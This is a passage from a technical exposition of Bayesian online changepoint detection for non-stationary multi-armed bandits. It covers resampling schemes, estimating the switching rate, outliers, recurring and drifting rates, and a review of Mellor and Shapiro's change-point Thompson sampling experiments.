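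Shuffling can break this limit. If the agent took the light hypotheses in the order 3, 1, 2, 0, some offsets would leave runlengths 1 and 0 as the only light survivors. The agent would lose both runlengths 3 and 2, which held 0.281 between them, and would no longer consider the most plausible switch, the one between the two 1s and the two 0s. The ordered method cannot produce this result. Neighbouring runlengths have almost the same counts, so the agent loses little when it drops one and keeps the next.

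The order of the hypotheses makes no difference when the agent drops one at a time. With M = 4 in the example, κ is 0.135, and the weights of runlengths 3, 1 and 0 are below it. Their probabilities of being dropped are 1 − w/κ, or 46%, 28% and 26%. These add up to 100% and exactly one hypothesis is dropped, so they fully describe the procedure. Fearnhead and Liu point out that M = N − 1 is the natural choice when each observation has a fixed time limit, but that it may be better in practice to remove several hypotheses at once. Mellor and Shapiro say that resampling happens when the list reaches N, but not how many hypotheses remain afterwards.

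### Fixing the error instead of the number

Since κ limits the error from each resampling, an agent can also choose κ in advance and let the number of hypotheses vary. Fearnhead and Liu call this stratified rejection control. The agent keeps every hypothesis with a weight of at least κ and resamples the rest with a random offset, as before.

With κ = 0.15 in the example, runlengths 4 and 2 are heavy. The other three weights sum to 0.270, or 1.8κ, so two of them survive in 80% of cases and one in the other 20%. The new weights may sum to slightly more or less than 1, so the agent has to normalise them. This changes the limit on the cumulative error from κ to κ/(1 − κ), which is almost the same for small κ.

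The number of hypotheses kept varies with the data. When Fearnhead and Liu ran the method on Blocks, a test signal with obvious jumps, the number fell to nearly one at each jump and grew again afterwards. Because the method can't guarantee a maximum, they recommend it mainly for data that has already been collected. An agent that must choose within a fixed time needs the version with a fixed M.

### How close the approximations come

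Fearnhead and Liu compared four resampling methods with the exact posterior on two more data sets: Heavisine, a smooth curve with jumps, and a series in which each value depends on the previous few in a way that switches three times. They measured the largest difference between the exact and approximate cumulative probabilities for the time of the last switch, averaged over all steps and 50 repetitions. All four methods used the same average number of hypotheses, 43 for Heavisine and 70 for the other series. Rejection control used κ = 10⁻⁶.

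| Data | Rejection control, ordered | Rejection control, unordered | Fixed number, five dropped at a time in order | Fixed number, one dropped at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavisine | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| Autoregressive series | 0.0000013 | 0.0000022 | 0.00022 | 0.00035 |

Going through the hypotheses in order reduces the error by about a third or slightly more in each pair. Letting the number of hypotheses vary instead of fixing it reduces the error further, by a factor of more than 100 on the second series. Fearnhead and Liu explain that towards the end of that series the fixed limit left too few hypotheses to describe the posterior, while rejection control could keep more.

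They also compared ordered rejection control with an earlier particle filter. Chopin (2007), in *Dynamic detection of change points in long time series*, gives each particle the time of the last switch and one randomly sampled value of the current parameters. At each step, every particle splits into one copy that continues the old run and another that starts a new run with freshly drawn parameters. Resampling then cuts the particles back to the original number, and randomly adjusting some of their parameters keeps the copies from becoming too alike.

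With 50,000 particles on the autoregressive series, Chopin's filter had an average error of 0.010 in the estimated probabilities of switches, compared with 0.002 for rejection control, which kept 70 hypotheses on average. Chopin's filter also took more than ten times as long to run. The main reason for the difference is that Fearnhead and Liu's hypotheses do not contain sampled parameters. For a Bernoulli arm, the Beta counts describe everything the agent believes about the rate, so one hypothesis can replace a large group of particles. Fearnhead and Liu's method is exact when it keeps as many hypotheses as there are data points, while Chopin's has sampling error with any number of particles.

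Chopin's approach works even when no such summary exists. Chopin used it for a model of daily market returns in which the size of each day's swing depends on recent swings. With 50,000 particles, a step took 1.2 seconds on a 2.8 GHz desktop computer.

In the largest test in their paper, Fearnhead and Liu looked for switches in the share of C and G bases along the human genome, which is roughly constant within long regions but varies between them. They divided 35 million bases of chromosome 1 into windows, counted the Cs and Gs in each and looked for switches in the average count. Rejection control with κ set to one in a million used 117 hypotheses on average, compared with over 3,500 without resampling, and the analysis took six seconds on a desktop PC. They present this as a test of whether the computation is practical and don't compare the result with the exact posterior.

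Other researchers have found that random resampling isn't always necessary. Caron, Gottardo and Doucet (2007), in *On-line Changepoint Detection and Parameter Estimation for Genome-wide Transcript Analysis*, deleted every hypothesis with a probability below one in a million and scaled up the rest. In their simulations, this had a lower mean squared error than stratified optimal resampling. Knoblauch and Damoulas (2018), in *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection*, report that discarding runlengths below a probability threshold, keeping a fixed number of the most probable runlengths, and using stratified rejection control all performed equally well.

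These results may not hold for a bandit that rarely switches. Caron and colleagues simulated segments that averaged about 21 observations, and their method kept about 20 hypotheses on average, so these hypotheses covered roughly one segment. In Mellor and Shapiro's simulations, a switch happens once in 10,000 steps, and a correct new hypothesis may have to survive hundreds of steps with a tiny weight.

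### A dropped hypothesis cannot return

In the Heavisine test, κ was one in a million, but the average error was 0.013, about ten thousand times larger. κ limits the error from a single resampling, and even if the errors from 200 steps added up, they would total only 0.0002. The rest arises because the agent may drop a correct hypothesis while its weight is below one in a million. Later data could have multiplied that weight many times over, but a dropped particle cannot be "resurrected", as Fearnhead and Liu put it.

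They expect losing the correct hypothesis to do little damage, because ordered resampling should keep one that starts close to the right place. For a bandit arm whose rate has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, a hypothesis that starts five plays too early gives an estimate of about 0.26 after 50 plays at the new rate, compared with 0.21 for the correct one. After 200 plays, the estimates are 0.22 and 0.20. A hypothesis that starts a few plays too late is even less of a problem, since all its data come from the new rate. Because the agent creates a new hypothesis at every step, losing one delays detection of a switch but does not prevent it.

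Small changes can take a long time to detect. The drop from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 400 plays to become convincing. A hypothesis that starts later has to accumulate the same evidence from scratch, so losing all the early hypotheses after 200 plays could add as many as 200 plays to the delay. Chopin's simulations included a similar change, which took more than 150 observations to show up clearly. The filter still detected it because a few particles had kept the correct switching time all along.

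The agent's chance of losing such hypotheses depends on how κ compares with γ. κ can't exceed the total weight of all hypotheses except the heaviest, divided by M − 1. In a stable stretch of 10,000 plays, that total is typically 2%. With M = 500, κ is then at most about 0.00004, which is below a switching rate of 0.0001, so a new hypothesis is certain to survive its first resampling. With M = 50, κ could be as high as 0.0004, and a new hypothesis might have only a one in four chance of surviving.

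The switch hypotheses that do survive would have four times their original weight, so the agent would infer a switch more readily. A switch would overtake a long record at 0.8 after six failures in a row instead of about seven or eight. A short list therefore makes the agent take longer to detect some switches and react too strongly to some false alarms, although its beliefs right after each resampling are correct on average.

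Chopin noticed the same difficulty. A single observation is seldom strong evidence of a switch, so few of the particles that start a new run at the right moment survive the first resampling, even if they would soon have become dominant. Chopin multiplies the weights of young particles before resampling and divides them by the same factor afterwards, which raises their chance of surviving without changing their expected weight. The factor is 32 for a run of one observation and falls to 1.4 for a run of ten. Without this correction, estimates near switches varied up to six times as much between repeated runs of the algorithm, while results elsewhere were similar. The same correction would work on a list of runlength hypotheses, for the same reason.

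Bandits pose a further problem that a single stream of data doesn't, because the evidence for a switch may be in an arm the agent isn't playing. Suppose all arms switch together with γ = 1/10,000, and the agent has played A for 2,000 steps since it last tried B, with A's reward rate steady at 0.8. Every hypothesis of a switch during those steps has Beta(1, 1) counts for B. Together, these hypotheses typically have about 0.9% of the weight, but if B's old record is poor, they account for nearly all the agent's exploration of B.

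If the agent deletes every hypothesis with a weight below one in 100,000, only those from about the last 100 steps remain, with a total weight of about 0.2%. The agent then retries B roughly a fifth as often as it should, though B may have become the better arm. When the agent does try B and succeeds, it believes more strongly that the arms have switched. The surviving hypotheses contain at most 100 plays of A, so this growing belief makes the agent forget most of what it knows about A. Random resampling that keeps the same number of hypotheses would preserve the total weight of 0.9% on average and spread the survivors over all 2,000 steps.

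## Setting the switching rate, and what happens when the model is wrong

The recursion needs a value for γ and assumes that each arm's rate stays fixed until it jumps to an unrelated value. The agent doesn't observe γ but can estimate it as it goes, with some drawbacks. Errors in the assumption about how rates change are harder to correct, and their effects depend on whether the data contain false readings, arms return to old rates, or rates drift.

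### How γ sets the delay

Suppose an arm has a long record at rate p, the agent keeps playing it, and its rate switches to q. With each further reward, the hypothesis of a switch gains on the full history by the ratio of the probabilities that the two gave to that reward. The average logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new rate from the old:

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

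D is zero when the old and new reward rates are equal, and grows as the new rewards become less plausible under the old rate. The switch hypothesis starts with weight γ, while the full-history hypothesis has weight close to 1. The switch hypothesis therefore starts about ln(1/γ) behind in log weight and catches up after roughly ln(1/γ)/D plays.

| γ | Fall from 0.8 to 0.2 (D = 0.83) | Fall from 0.8 to 0.5 (D = 0.22) | Fall from 0.8 to 0.7 (D = 0.028) |
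|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 plays | 21 plays | 160 plays |
| 0.001 | 8 | 31 | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 41 | 330 |
| 0.00001 | 14 | 52 | 410 |

The size of the change matters far more than γ. Making γ ten times smaller adds about three plays for the large fall and about 80 for the small one.

The formula does not account for having to learn the new rate. A fresh hypothesis starts from Beta(1, 1) and predicts badly at first, which lowers its likelihood after n plays by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi q(1-q))}$. At γ = 0.0001, this lengthens the wait from 11 plays to about 13 for the large fall, and from 330 to about 430 for the small one. These figures are for the single hypothesis that starts at exactly the right play. The agent also adds the weights of neighbouring hypotheses, so the total weight on a recent switch passes one half somewhat sooner.

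If γ is too high, the agent gives too much weight to switches that didn't happen. For an arm that has stayed at 0.8 for n plays, the false switch hypotheses together typically have odds of about 2γ√n against the full history. After 10,000 plays, their combined weight is 2% if γ is 0.0001 but about 17% if γ is 0.001. Under global switching, the other arms would be nearly unknown if any of these hypotheses were true, so the agent explores them needlessly between switches. A γ that is ten times too low adds only the few extra plays per switch shown in the table, as long as the switch shows up in the arm being played. Under per-arm switching, it also lengthens the wait before retrying a neglected arm from 316 steps to 1,000.

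The Beta(1, 1) prior for new rates also matters. Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, remark that the recursion's performance is highly sensitive to its settings, including those of the model that predicts the data within a run. With advertisements, for example, the best one might get clicks from 4% of viewers. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so 96% of draws from it exceed 0.04, and PA-CTS would retry a neglected advertisement after about 140 steps instead of 316. With a Beta(1, 30) prior, whose mean is about 3%, the wait would be about 260 steps. Mellor and Shapiro's pseudocode takes the prior counts as inputs, so the prior is easy to change.

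### Learning γ from the rewards

Mellor and Shapiro estimate γ with a method by Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010). Wilson's group allowed the switching rate itself to change from time to time, while Mellor and Shapiro use the simplest case, one constant but unknown γ. At each step, a switch either happens or doesn't, so γ is like the reward rate of an arm and can have a Beta posterior of its own. If a hypothesis includes a switches in t steps, its belief about γ is Beta(a + 1, t − a + 1), with mean (a + 1)/(t + 2). The agent stores a with each hypothesis and uses this mean as the switching probability:

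$$\begin{aligned}
w_{t+1}(r+1,\,a) &\propto \frac{t-a+1}{t+2}\;\pi_t(r)\;w_t(r,a) \\
w_{t+1}(0,\,a+1) &\propto \frac{a+1}{t+2}\;\sum_r \pi_t(r)\;w_t(r,a)
\end{aligned}$$

As before, $\pi_t(r)$ is the probability of the reward under runlength r. Mellor and Shapiro print the second line with runlength r on the left instead of zero, and without the sum. Code copied from their version would count a switch but keep using the old run's data.

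The agent now needs a weight for every possible pair of runlength and switch count. After t rewards there are 1 + t(t+1)/2 of these pairs, which is 11 after four rewards, 5,051 after a hundred and about 50 million after 10,000. Hypotheses with the same runlength can share one set of Beta counts for the arms, because earlier switches don't affect the current reward rates, but each hypothesis still needs its own weight. Mellor and Shapiro keep the list finite with the same resampling as before. After a hundred switches, though, twenty or thirty switch counts may well be plausible for each runlength. A list of 500 hypotheses would then cover only about twenty runlengths, and many of the hypotheses would have nearly the same estimate of γ.

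A uniform prior on γ also makes the agent expect frequent switches at first, because the prior's mean is one half. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the full history has a weight of 0.52 when γ is fixed at 0.1 and 0.12 when the agent learns γ from scratch.

Normally the agent's estimate of γ falls when there are no switches, and if the agent is sure that nothing has switched in t steps, the estimate is 1/(t + 2). But with 0-or-1 rewards, an arm that switches before every play can look the same as one that never switches. If the rate is redrawn uniformly before every play, the rewards are fair coin flips, exactly as they are for an arm that stays at 0.5. After 100 plays of such an arm, the hypothesis that it switched every time is about eight times as likely as the hypothesis that it never did, because under the second hypothesis the agent has to learn the rate. For an arm that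 stays at 0.8, the agent can tell the two hypotheses apart within a few dozen plays.

### What learning γ costs

In Mellor and Shapiro's simulation of global switching, Global-CTS chose the wrong arm about 5,900 times per run with a fixed switching rate γ and about 6,700 times, or 14% more, when it learned γ. Under per-arm switching, PA-CTS made 13,000 wrong choices with a fixed γ and 30,800 when it learned γ. The fixed values came from tuning on the PASCAL challenge, a 2006 bandit competition, so they may not have matched the true rate.

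The learning version of PA-CTS estimates a separate γ for every arm, and Mellor and Shapiro suggest that it does not learn these quickly enough. A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent is certain that an arm kept its rate for m steps, and then leaves the arm idle for n steps. Averaged over what it believes about γ, the chance that the arm has switched since is

$$1-\int_0^1 (m+1)(1-\gamma)^{m}(1-\gamma)^{n}\,d\gamma \;=\; \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

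| Idle steps | γ known to be 0.0001 | Learned from 10,000 steps | Learned from 1,000 steps | Learned from 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 316 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 24% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |

The agent needs about 10,000 informative steps on an arm before the learned switching rate works as well as the true one. It soon gets them on the best arm but not on a neglected one, because idle steps produce no rewards and a single retry gives little evidence of whether the arm switched in the meantime. After 100 informative steps, the agent would retry a bad arm within about 35 steps instead of 316.

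A global learner performs much better because it pools the rewards of all arms into one estimate. In Mellor and Shapiro's per-arm environment, the global algorithm made 13,800 wrong choices whether it learned γ or not. That is fewer than half as many as the learning version of PA-CTS made, even though only PA-CTS assumed the right kind of switching. A compromise is to keep a separate runlength posterior for each arm but let all arms share one γ. Mellor and Shapiro mention this option but did not test it. It should help if the arms switch about equally often, but would mislead the agent if one arm switches much more often than the rest.

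### Following the gradient instead

A cheaper approach is to keep a single value of γ and adjust it to make the observed rewards more probable. The recursion already produces the quantity needed, since the normalising constant $Z_t$ is the probability the agent gave to reward t. Saatçi and colleagues add up ln Z over the data and differentiate with respect to γ. The derivative obeys a recursion of its own, which follows from the chain rule. With J for the joint probabilities from before and J′ for their derivatives:

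$$\begin{aligned}
J'_t(r+1) &= \pi_t(r)\left[(1-\gamma)\,J'_{t-1}(r) - J_{t-1}(r)\right] \\
J'_t(0) &= \sum_r \pi_t(r)\left[\gamma\,J'_{t-1}(r) + J_{t-1}(r)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

This adds one number per hypothesis, so the list doesn't grow quadratically. A standard optimiser then uses the derivative to improve γ. In their experiments, Saatçi and colleagues fitted the settings on an initial stretch of data and then kept them fixed. For a record of the Nile's annual low-water levels, they fitted on the years 622 to 821 and tested on 822 to 1284. A bandit that has to act from its first step doesn't have such data unless old logs exist.

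Estimates of γ from little data are unreliable. For the four rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the most probable value of γ is about 0.75, but the rewards are only about one and a half times as probable at that value as at 0.1. An agent that adopted the estimate of 0.75 would discard nearly everything it learned. Wilson's method avoids this by keeping the whole range of plausible values.

Mellor and Shapiro considered an earlier form of the gradient method, by Turner, Saatçi and Rasmussen (2009), and reported that in initial trials it did not perform well when it adapted the rate at every step. Caron, Doucet and Gottardo (2011), in *On-line changepoint detection and parameter estimation with application to genomic data*, do adapt at every step, and control the instability by shrinking the steps:

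$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t\,\nabla \ln P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

θ contains all the model's unknown parameters, including those that govern the switches. The step sizes $\varepsilon_t$ must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1/t does. The estimate can then move as far as it needs to, while its random fluctuations die out. In the 2007 report on the same method, Caron and colleagues note that under regularity conditions the estimate converges to a local maximum of the long-run likelihood, which need not be the best one. With particles, the computation grows in proportion to the number of data points and the number of hypotheses. Shrinking steps suit a constant γ, but they make the agent slow to notice if switches become more frequent late in the run. Idle arms also remain a problem, because an arm that the agent doesn't play contributes no gradient.

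### False readings

An outlier is a reading that doesn't come from the arm's reward distribution, such as a sensor fault. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) points out that a model like this one may infer two switches, one just before the outlier and one just after. In a bandit, the second switch does the lasting damage, because once the agent infers it, the agent treats every reward from before the outlier as out of date.

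Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 around their mean, new means come from a prior with a standard deviation of 10, and γ is 0.0001. One reading six standard deviations from the old mean gives a switch more than 99% of the weight. If the next reading is normal, the weight returns to the full history, because one extreme reading is still more probable than two switches. If the first reading is instead eight standard deviations away, two switches are more probable, and the agent permanently forgets its earlier record.

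A single 0-or-1 reward can't do this unless the arm's rate is extremely close to 0 or 1, but a burst of false readings can. Suppose a logging fault records a 0 for every play of an arm that really pays 0.8. After ten false 0s, a few successes still restore the old run, as with the false alarm described earlier. After about fifteen, two switches become the more probable explanation, and the agent relearns the arm's rate from scratch even though the rate never changed.

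Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep the runlength recursion but change the posterior within each run. They base it on the slope of the model's log density at each observation, weighted so that extreme observations have little influence. The update stays in closed form for many standard models, and for one-dimensional data it runs as fast as the original algorithm.

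They tested it on series of 600 points with six real switches and 2% outliers. Of the switches it reported, 91% were real, compared with 60% for the standard recursion, and both found a similar share of the real ones (88% and 83%). They conclude that the robustness causes no delay, but the average delay was slightly longer, 1.6 points against 1.1. With ten repetitions and a wide spread, this difference could be chance. They also ran both methods on the Dow Jones index for the day in April 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The index fell 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard recursion reported three switches and the robust one reported none.

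This method doesn't carry over directly to a Bernoulli bandit, because it relies on a derivative with respect to the observation, which doesn't exist when a reward can only be 0 or 1. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* uses the older remedy of a heavy-tailed distribution, but that is also unavailable here because a distribution over two outcomes has no tails. More fundamentally, a false 0 looks exactly like a real one, so weighting individual rewards by how extreme they are can't help, and the agent has to judge bursts of rewards instead.

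Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, add an outlier state with its own fixed distribution. They built it for satellite images of forest in Myanmar, where clouds sometimes get past the filters and look like felled trees. Their recursion tracks the most recent outlier along with the runlength, and removes that observation from the run's totals if it was probably false. A bandit model could have a similar state in which every reward is 0, provided the state could last for several plays. Until successes resumed, the model still couldn't tell a fault from an arm whose reward rate had really dropped to zero.

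Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, allow a change of regime only once per batch of B observations. They prove that down-weighting extreme observations is not enough on its own for their model, because a new regime has such a broad prior that it always fits an extreme reading better than an established one does. In their experiment, heavy tails also failed to stop extreme readings from creating new regimes. Batching stopped this, but it raised the average delay from 0.2 observations for the unprotected version to 3.4. For the bandit with the logging fault, a batch would have to be longer than the burst. A batch of 20 plays would withstand 15 false 0s, but it would also delay the response to a genuine fall from 0.8 to 0.2 beyond the usual 13 or so plays. Some such delay is unavoidable, and *Online change point detection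 under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) derives lower bounds on the delay of any detector when the data contain outliers.

### Rates that come back

If customers behave one way on weekdays and another at weekends, an agent that restarts from the prior after every switch relearns both patterns every week. Mellor and Shapiro found that the PASCAL challenge's environments were periodic, but they had not designed their algorithms for periodic environments.

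Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, replace the runlength by a hidden state that can recur, such as a user's current mood or intent. In the simplest version, the agent already knows every arm's average reward in each state, from offline data, and how likely each state is to follow each other one. It stores one probability per state and updates it after a reward R from arm A:

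$$P_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s P_t(s)\;P(s' \mid s)\;P(R \mid A, s)$$

This has the same form as the runlength recursion, but the list of states never grows. For Thompson sampling, the agent draws a state and plays the best arm for that state. After a switch, it only has to recognise the new state to know the reward rates of all the arms, including those it hasn't played for weeks. Under Global-CTS, an agent with ten arms would have to relearn all ten rates.

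Hong and colleagues also cover the case where the agent has only a rough idea of the states. The agent then runs a particle filter. Each particle holds a guessed sequence of past states, reward counts for every state, and counts of the moves between states. The agent plays the arm with the highest weighted average reward across the particles. This resembles the averaging method of Alami and colleagues and may explore too little for the same reason. Both of Hong and colleagues' versions need the number of states in advance, and neither can account for a state that has not been seen before.

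Yiu and colleagues' method has no such limit. It keeps a library of regimes, and at each opportunity it either returns to an old one or creates a new one. It is more likely to return to regimes the data have visited often. In a test with three recurring regimes and occasional extreme outliers, the library with outlier protection had a typical prediction error of 46, compared with 123 for the standard runlength recursion. Without the protection, the library's error was 102 and it created more than 30 spurious regimes. An offline method that analysed the whole series at once had an error of 2.9. On hourly electricity demand, the gap between the protected library and the runlength recursion was smaller, with errors of 0.47 and 0.80.

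These were forecasting tests, in which the data arrived regardless of what the algorithm did. A bandit agent has to recognise a returning regime from the few arms it plays, which is harder if the regimes differ mainly in arms it has rarely played lately. But if only one arm returns to an earlier rate and the agent has already detected the change, the library saves it little more than the few dozen plays needed to learn one rate roughly.

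### Rates that drift

When a rate moves gradually, no runlength is correct, and the agent has to trade off using outdated rewards against using too few, as it would with a sliding window. The recursion handles gradual change poorly. Suppose an arm's rate falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 over 10,000 plays, and γ is 0.0001. Around the middle of the fall, splitting a run of 2n plays into two halves raises the log probability of the rewards by about n³v², where v is the change in the rate per play. For the split to be favoured, this gain has to exceed ln(1/γ), which is 9.2, plus about 3 for learning another rate. It does so when n is about 1,500, so the run is about 3,000 plays long.

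The agent's record grows to roughly 3,000 plays, the weight then shifts to hypotheses covering about the latest 1,500, and the cycle repeats. Its estimate trails the true rate by about 0.05 to 0.09. This lag hardly matters if the other arms are far worse, but the agent misses some reward if the arm is about to lose its lead. An agent that learned γ would probably settle on a rate near one switch every 1,500 steps, even though no switch ever happened. This would give it a slightly shorter memory, which may help explain why a version that learns its switching rates made the fewest mistakes in Mellor and Shapiro's drifting environment.

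Alternatively, the model within each run can describe gradual change. Saatçi and colleagues do this with Gaussian processes, distributions over smooth curves, so that a switch marks a break in the pattern rather than any change in level. On the Nile data, allowing for switches improved a model that predicted each year's level from the previous ones, but not one that fitted a smooth curve over time. Without pruning, the total computation grows with the fourth power of the length of the series, compared with the square for the recursion with Beta counts.

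## How the algorithms have performed in experiments

Mellor and Shapiro tested change-point Thompson sampling (CTS) more widely than anyone has since, on three simulated environments, a competition benchmark, news clicks and currency prices. They ran eight versions: Global-CTS, PA-CTS, a variant of each (marked "2") that leaves unpulled arms unchanged, and all four again with γ learned instead of fixed. They compared these mainly with UCB, which weights all past rewards equally, and Discounted UCB, which reduces the weight of past rewards at every step. Thomas Jaksch had submitted Discounted UCB to the 2006 PASCAL bandit challenge, where it did about as well as the winner. Mellor and Shapiro did not test ordinary Thompson sampling, so we can't tell from their results how much of any gain comes from tracking the runlength.

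Mellor and Shapiro ran each algorithm 100 times in simulation, for a million steps per run. They tuned every algorithm's parameters on the PASCAL challenge and used the same values everywhere else, so tuning didn't favour CTS in the simulations. The paper doesn't list the tuned values.

### What the scores measure

Mellor and Shapiro's captions describe the scores as thousands of mistakes, meaning plays of an arm that was not the best. This is unlikely to be right, because a random policy choosing among K arms picks a wrong one on a fraction (K − 1)/K of steps, which is at least half. It should therefore make at least 500,000 mistakes in a million steps, but its score is 333.1 thousand.

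The number fits lost reward much better. The best of K uniformly drawn rates averages K/(K + 1) and a random choice earns 1/2, so the random policy loses

$$\frac{K}{K+1}-\frac{1}{2}$$

per step. With five arms this is exactly 1/3, or 333 thousand in a million steps. The paper doesn't state the number of arms in these tests, so this is an inference, but the random policy's score under per-arm switching (336.4) supports it too.

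The table gives all the scores in thousands per run. If the inference is right, the scores are regret, so a score of 5.9 means 5,900 lost rewards and more than 5,900 wrong choices. The ranking of the algorithms stays the same.

| Algorithm | Global switching | Per-arm switching | Drifting rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-CTS | 5.9 | 13.8 | not given |
| Global-CTS, γ learned | 6.7 | 13.8 | 116.6 |
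| PA-CTS | 12.1 | 13.0 | 107.1 |
| PA-CTS, γ learned | 29.4 | 30.8 | 117.0 |
| Global-CTS2 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 134.1 |
| Global-CTS2, γ learned | 10.3 | 15.8 | 100.9 |
| PA-CTS2 | 49.6 | 67.1 | 148.9 |
| PA-CTS2, γ learned | 25.6 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| Discounted UCB | 15.5 | 16.8 | 162.4 |
| UCB | 178.3 | 175.1 | 194.5 |
| Random choice | 333.1 | 336.4 | 325.9 |

### When the arms really do switch

Under global switching, a run had about 100 switches, and Global-CTS lost about 59 rewards per switch. The best of the five arms yields about 8,300 rewards on average between two switches, so the loss is about 0.7%. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because even an agent that knew when the switch happened would have to learn five new rates. Trying each arm once loses 1.67 rewards on average, so a loss of 59 rewards is equivalent to trying every arm about 35 times.

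Discounted UCB lost 155 rewards per switch and UCB about 1,800. The standard errors are small (0.07 for Global-CTS and 0.27 for Discounted UCB, in thousands), so chance can't explain the gap. Mellor and Shapiro also plotted the runlength posterior for single runs with two arms. Global-CTS's posterior followed the real switches closely. PA-CTS's posterior followed them reasonably well, although PA-CTS learns about each arm from fewer rewards.

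The advantage over Discounted UCB is much smaller under per-arm switching. PA-CTS lost 13.0, Global-CTS 13.8 and Discounted UCB 16.8. Although PA-CTS uses the correct model for this kind of switching, it lost only 23% less than Discounted UCB, whereas Global-CTS lost 62% less under global switching.

The per-arm problem is harder, though not because it has more switches. Mellor and Shapiro don't give its switching rate. If each of the five arms switched once in 10,000 steps, Min and Russo's formula would give about 133 new best arms in a million steps, and PA-CTS would have lost about 98 rewards for each. Under global switching, the best arm stays the best after one switch in five, so there were about 80 new best arms, and Global-CTS lost about 74 rewards for each. The higher loss per new best arm in the per-arm problem probably comes from the agent having to find improvements in arms it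 isn't playing.

Global-CTS, which assumes that all arms switch together, lost only 6% more than PA-CTS when the arms switched independently. PA-CTS, which assumes independent switching, lost twice as much as Global-CTS when they switched together. An agent that doesn't know which kind of switching it faces would therefore do better with Global-CTS, at least with five arms that switch this rarely.

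The variants marked "2" did badly in both tests when γ was fixed. Learning γ improved them considerably, with Global-CTS2 going from 30.5 to 10.3 under global switching, possibly because an agent learning γ starts with a high estimate of how often switches occur, so it draws short runlengths more often and leaves a failing arm sooner. Learning γ didn't help the two main versions, as explained in the previous section.

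### When the rates drift

In the third simulation, every arm's rate changed at each step. The new rate was drawn from a normal distribution centred on the current rate and cut off at 0 and 1. Mellor and Shapiro give the variance as 0.03, which is a standard deviation of 0.17, but they probably meant a standard deviation of 0.03. A rate would typically move by 0.3 in three steps with a standard deviation of 0.17, and in about 100 steps with 0.03. An agent that sees a single 0 or 1 per step could hardly follow five arms changing at the faster pace well enough to lose only 95 rewards in a thousand steps, as the best algorithm did. The random policy's score also varied between runs about as much as a standard deviation of 0.03 would produce, and several times more than 0.17 would.

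Mellor and Shapiro report seven CTS scores for this test, leaving the entry for Global-CTS blank, and all seven are better than Discounted UCB's 162.4. The best is 94.8, for PA-CTS2 with γ learned, which came second to last among the CTS versions under per-arm switching. Since the true model has no switches, the result is some evidence that CTS tolerates a wrong model. Mellor (2014) argues more broadly in a doctoral thesis that an agent which assumes switching is often robust to many kinds of change. However, Discounted UCB was the only competing algorithm with a way to forget old rewards, and its discount came from the PASCAL challenge. It might have done much better with a discount suited to rates that change this fast.

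### The PASCAL challenge

The PASCAL environments simulate choosing content for a website. Five of the six change over time, mostly in regular cycles, and the sixth stays constant. Hartland and colleagues won the 2006 competition with Adapt-EvE, the detect-and-restart method described earlier. Mellor and Shapiro could not reproduce its published performance, so they copied its scores from the original paper and left it out of all their other tests. Lower scores are better.

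| Environment | Global-CTS | Global-CTS2 | PA-CTS | PA-CTS2 | Discounted UCB | Adapt-EvE, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent Swap | 27.9 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Daily Variation | 17.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Weekly Variation | 8.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Weekly Close Variation | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Long Gaussians | 4.4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
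| Constant | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Total | 67.2 | 35.8 | 39.6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 34.7 |

Global-CTS, which clearly performed best under global switching, did almost twice as badly here as Adapt-EvE. Most of the gap comes from Frequent Swap and Daily Variation. Mellor and Shapiro don't explain it, but a likely cause is that Global-CTS discards what it has learned about every arm whenever one arm's rewards seem to have changed. If the arms' rewards change at different times, much of that information is still valid. Global-CTS2 keeps old data on arms it isn't playing, and its total is about half that of Global-CTS.

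The top three totals, 34.7, 35.7 and 35.8, are too close to rank, since the uncertainty on Frequent Swap alone is about 1.3 for both Adapt-EvE and Global-CTS2. CTS had an advantage because Mellor and Shapiro tuned its parameters on the environments used in this comparison. Learning γ raised the totals of three of the four versions, in the worst case to 93.2 for PA-CTS, and left the Global-CTS total almost unchanged at 67.9. Random choice scored 321.3.

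Global-CTS did best in the Constant environment, where its posterior lets it use the whole history. It scored 0.6, or 0.3 when it learned γ, compared with 3.2 for Adapt-EvE and 5.5 for Discounted UCB (lower is better).

### News clicks and currency prices

Neither of Mellor and Shapiro's two sources of real-world data strongly supports their conclusion that CTS was the most effective method on such data.

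The first dataset was a log of clicks on the top story of Yahoo's front page. Mellor and Shapiro ignored the information about each reader and, for each run, picked five articles whose time on the site overlapped. They estimated each article's click rate from blocks of 1,000 time steps and scored the algorithms by regret divided by the number of plays. Random choice scored 0.800, the share of wrong picks expected with five articles, so regret here does seem to be the number of wrong picks.

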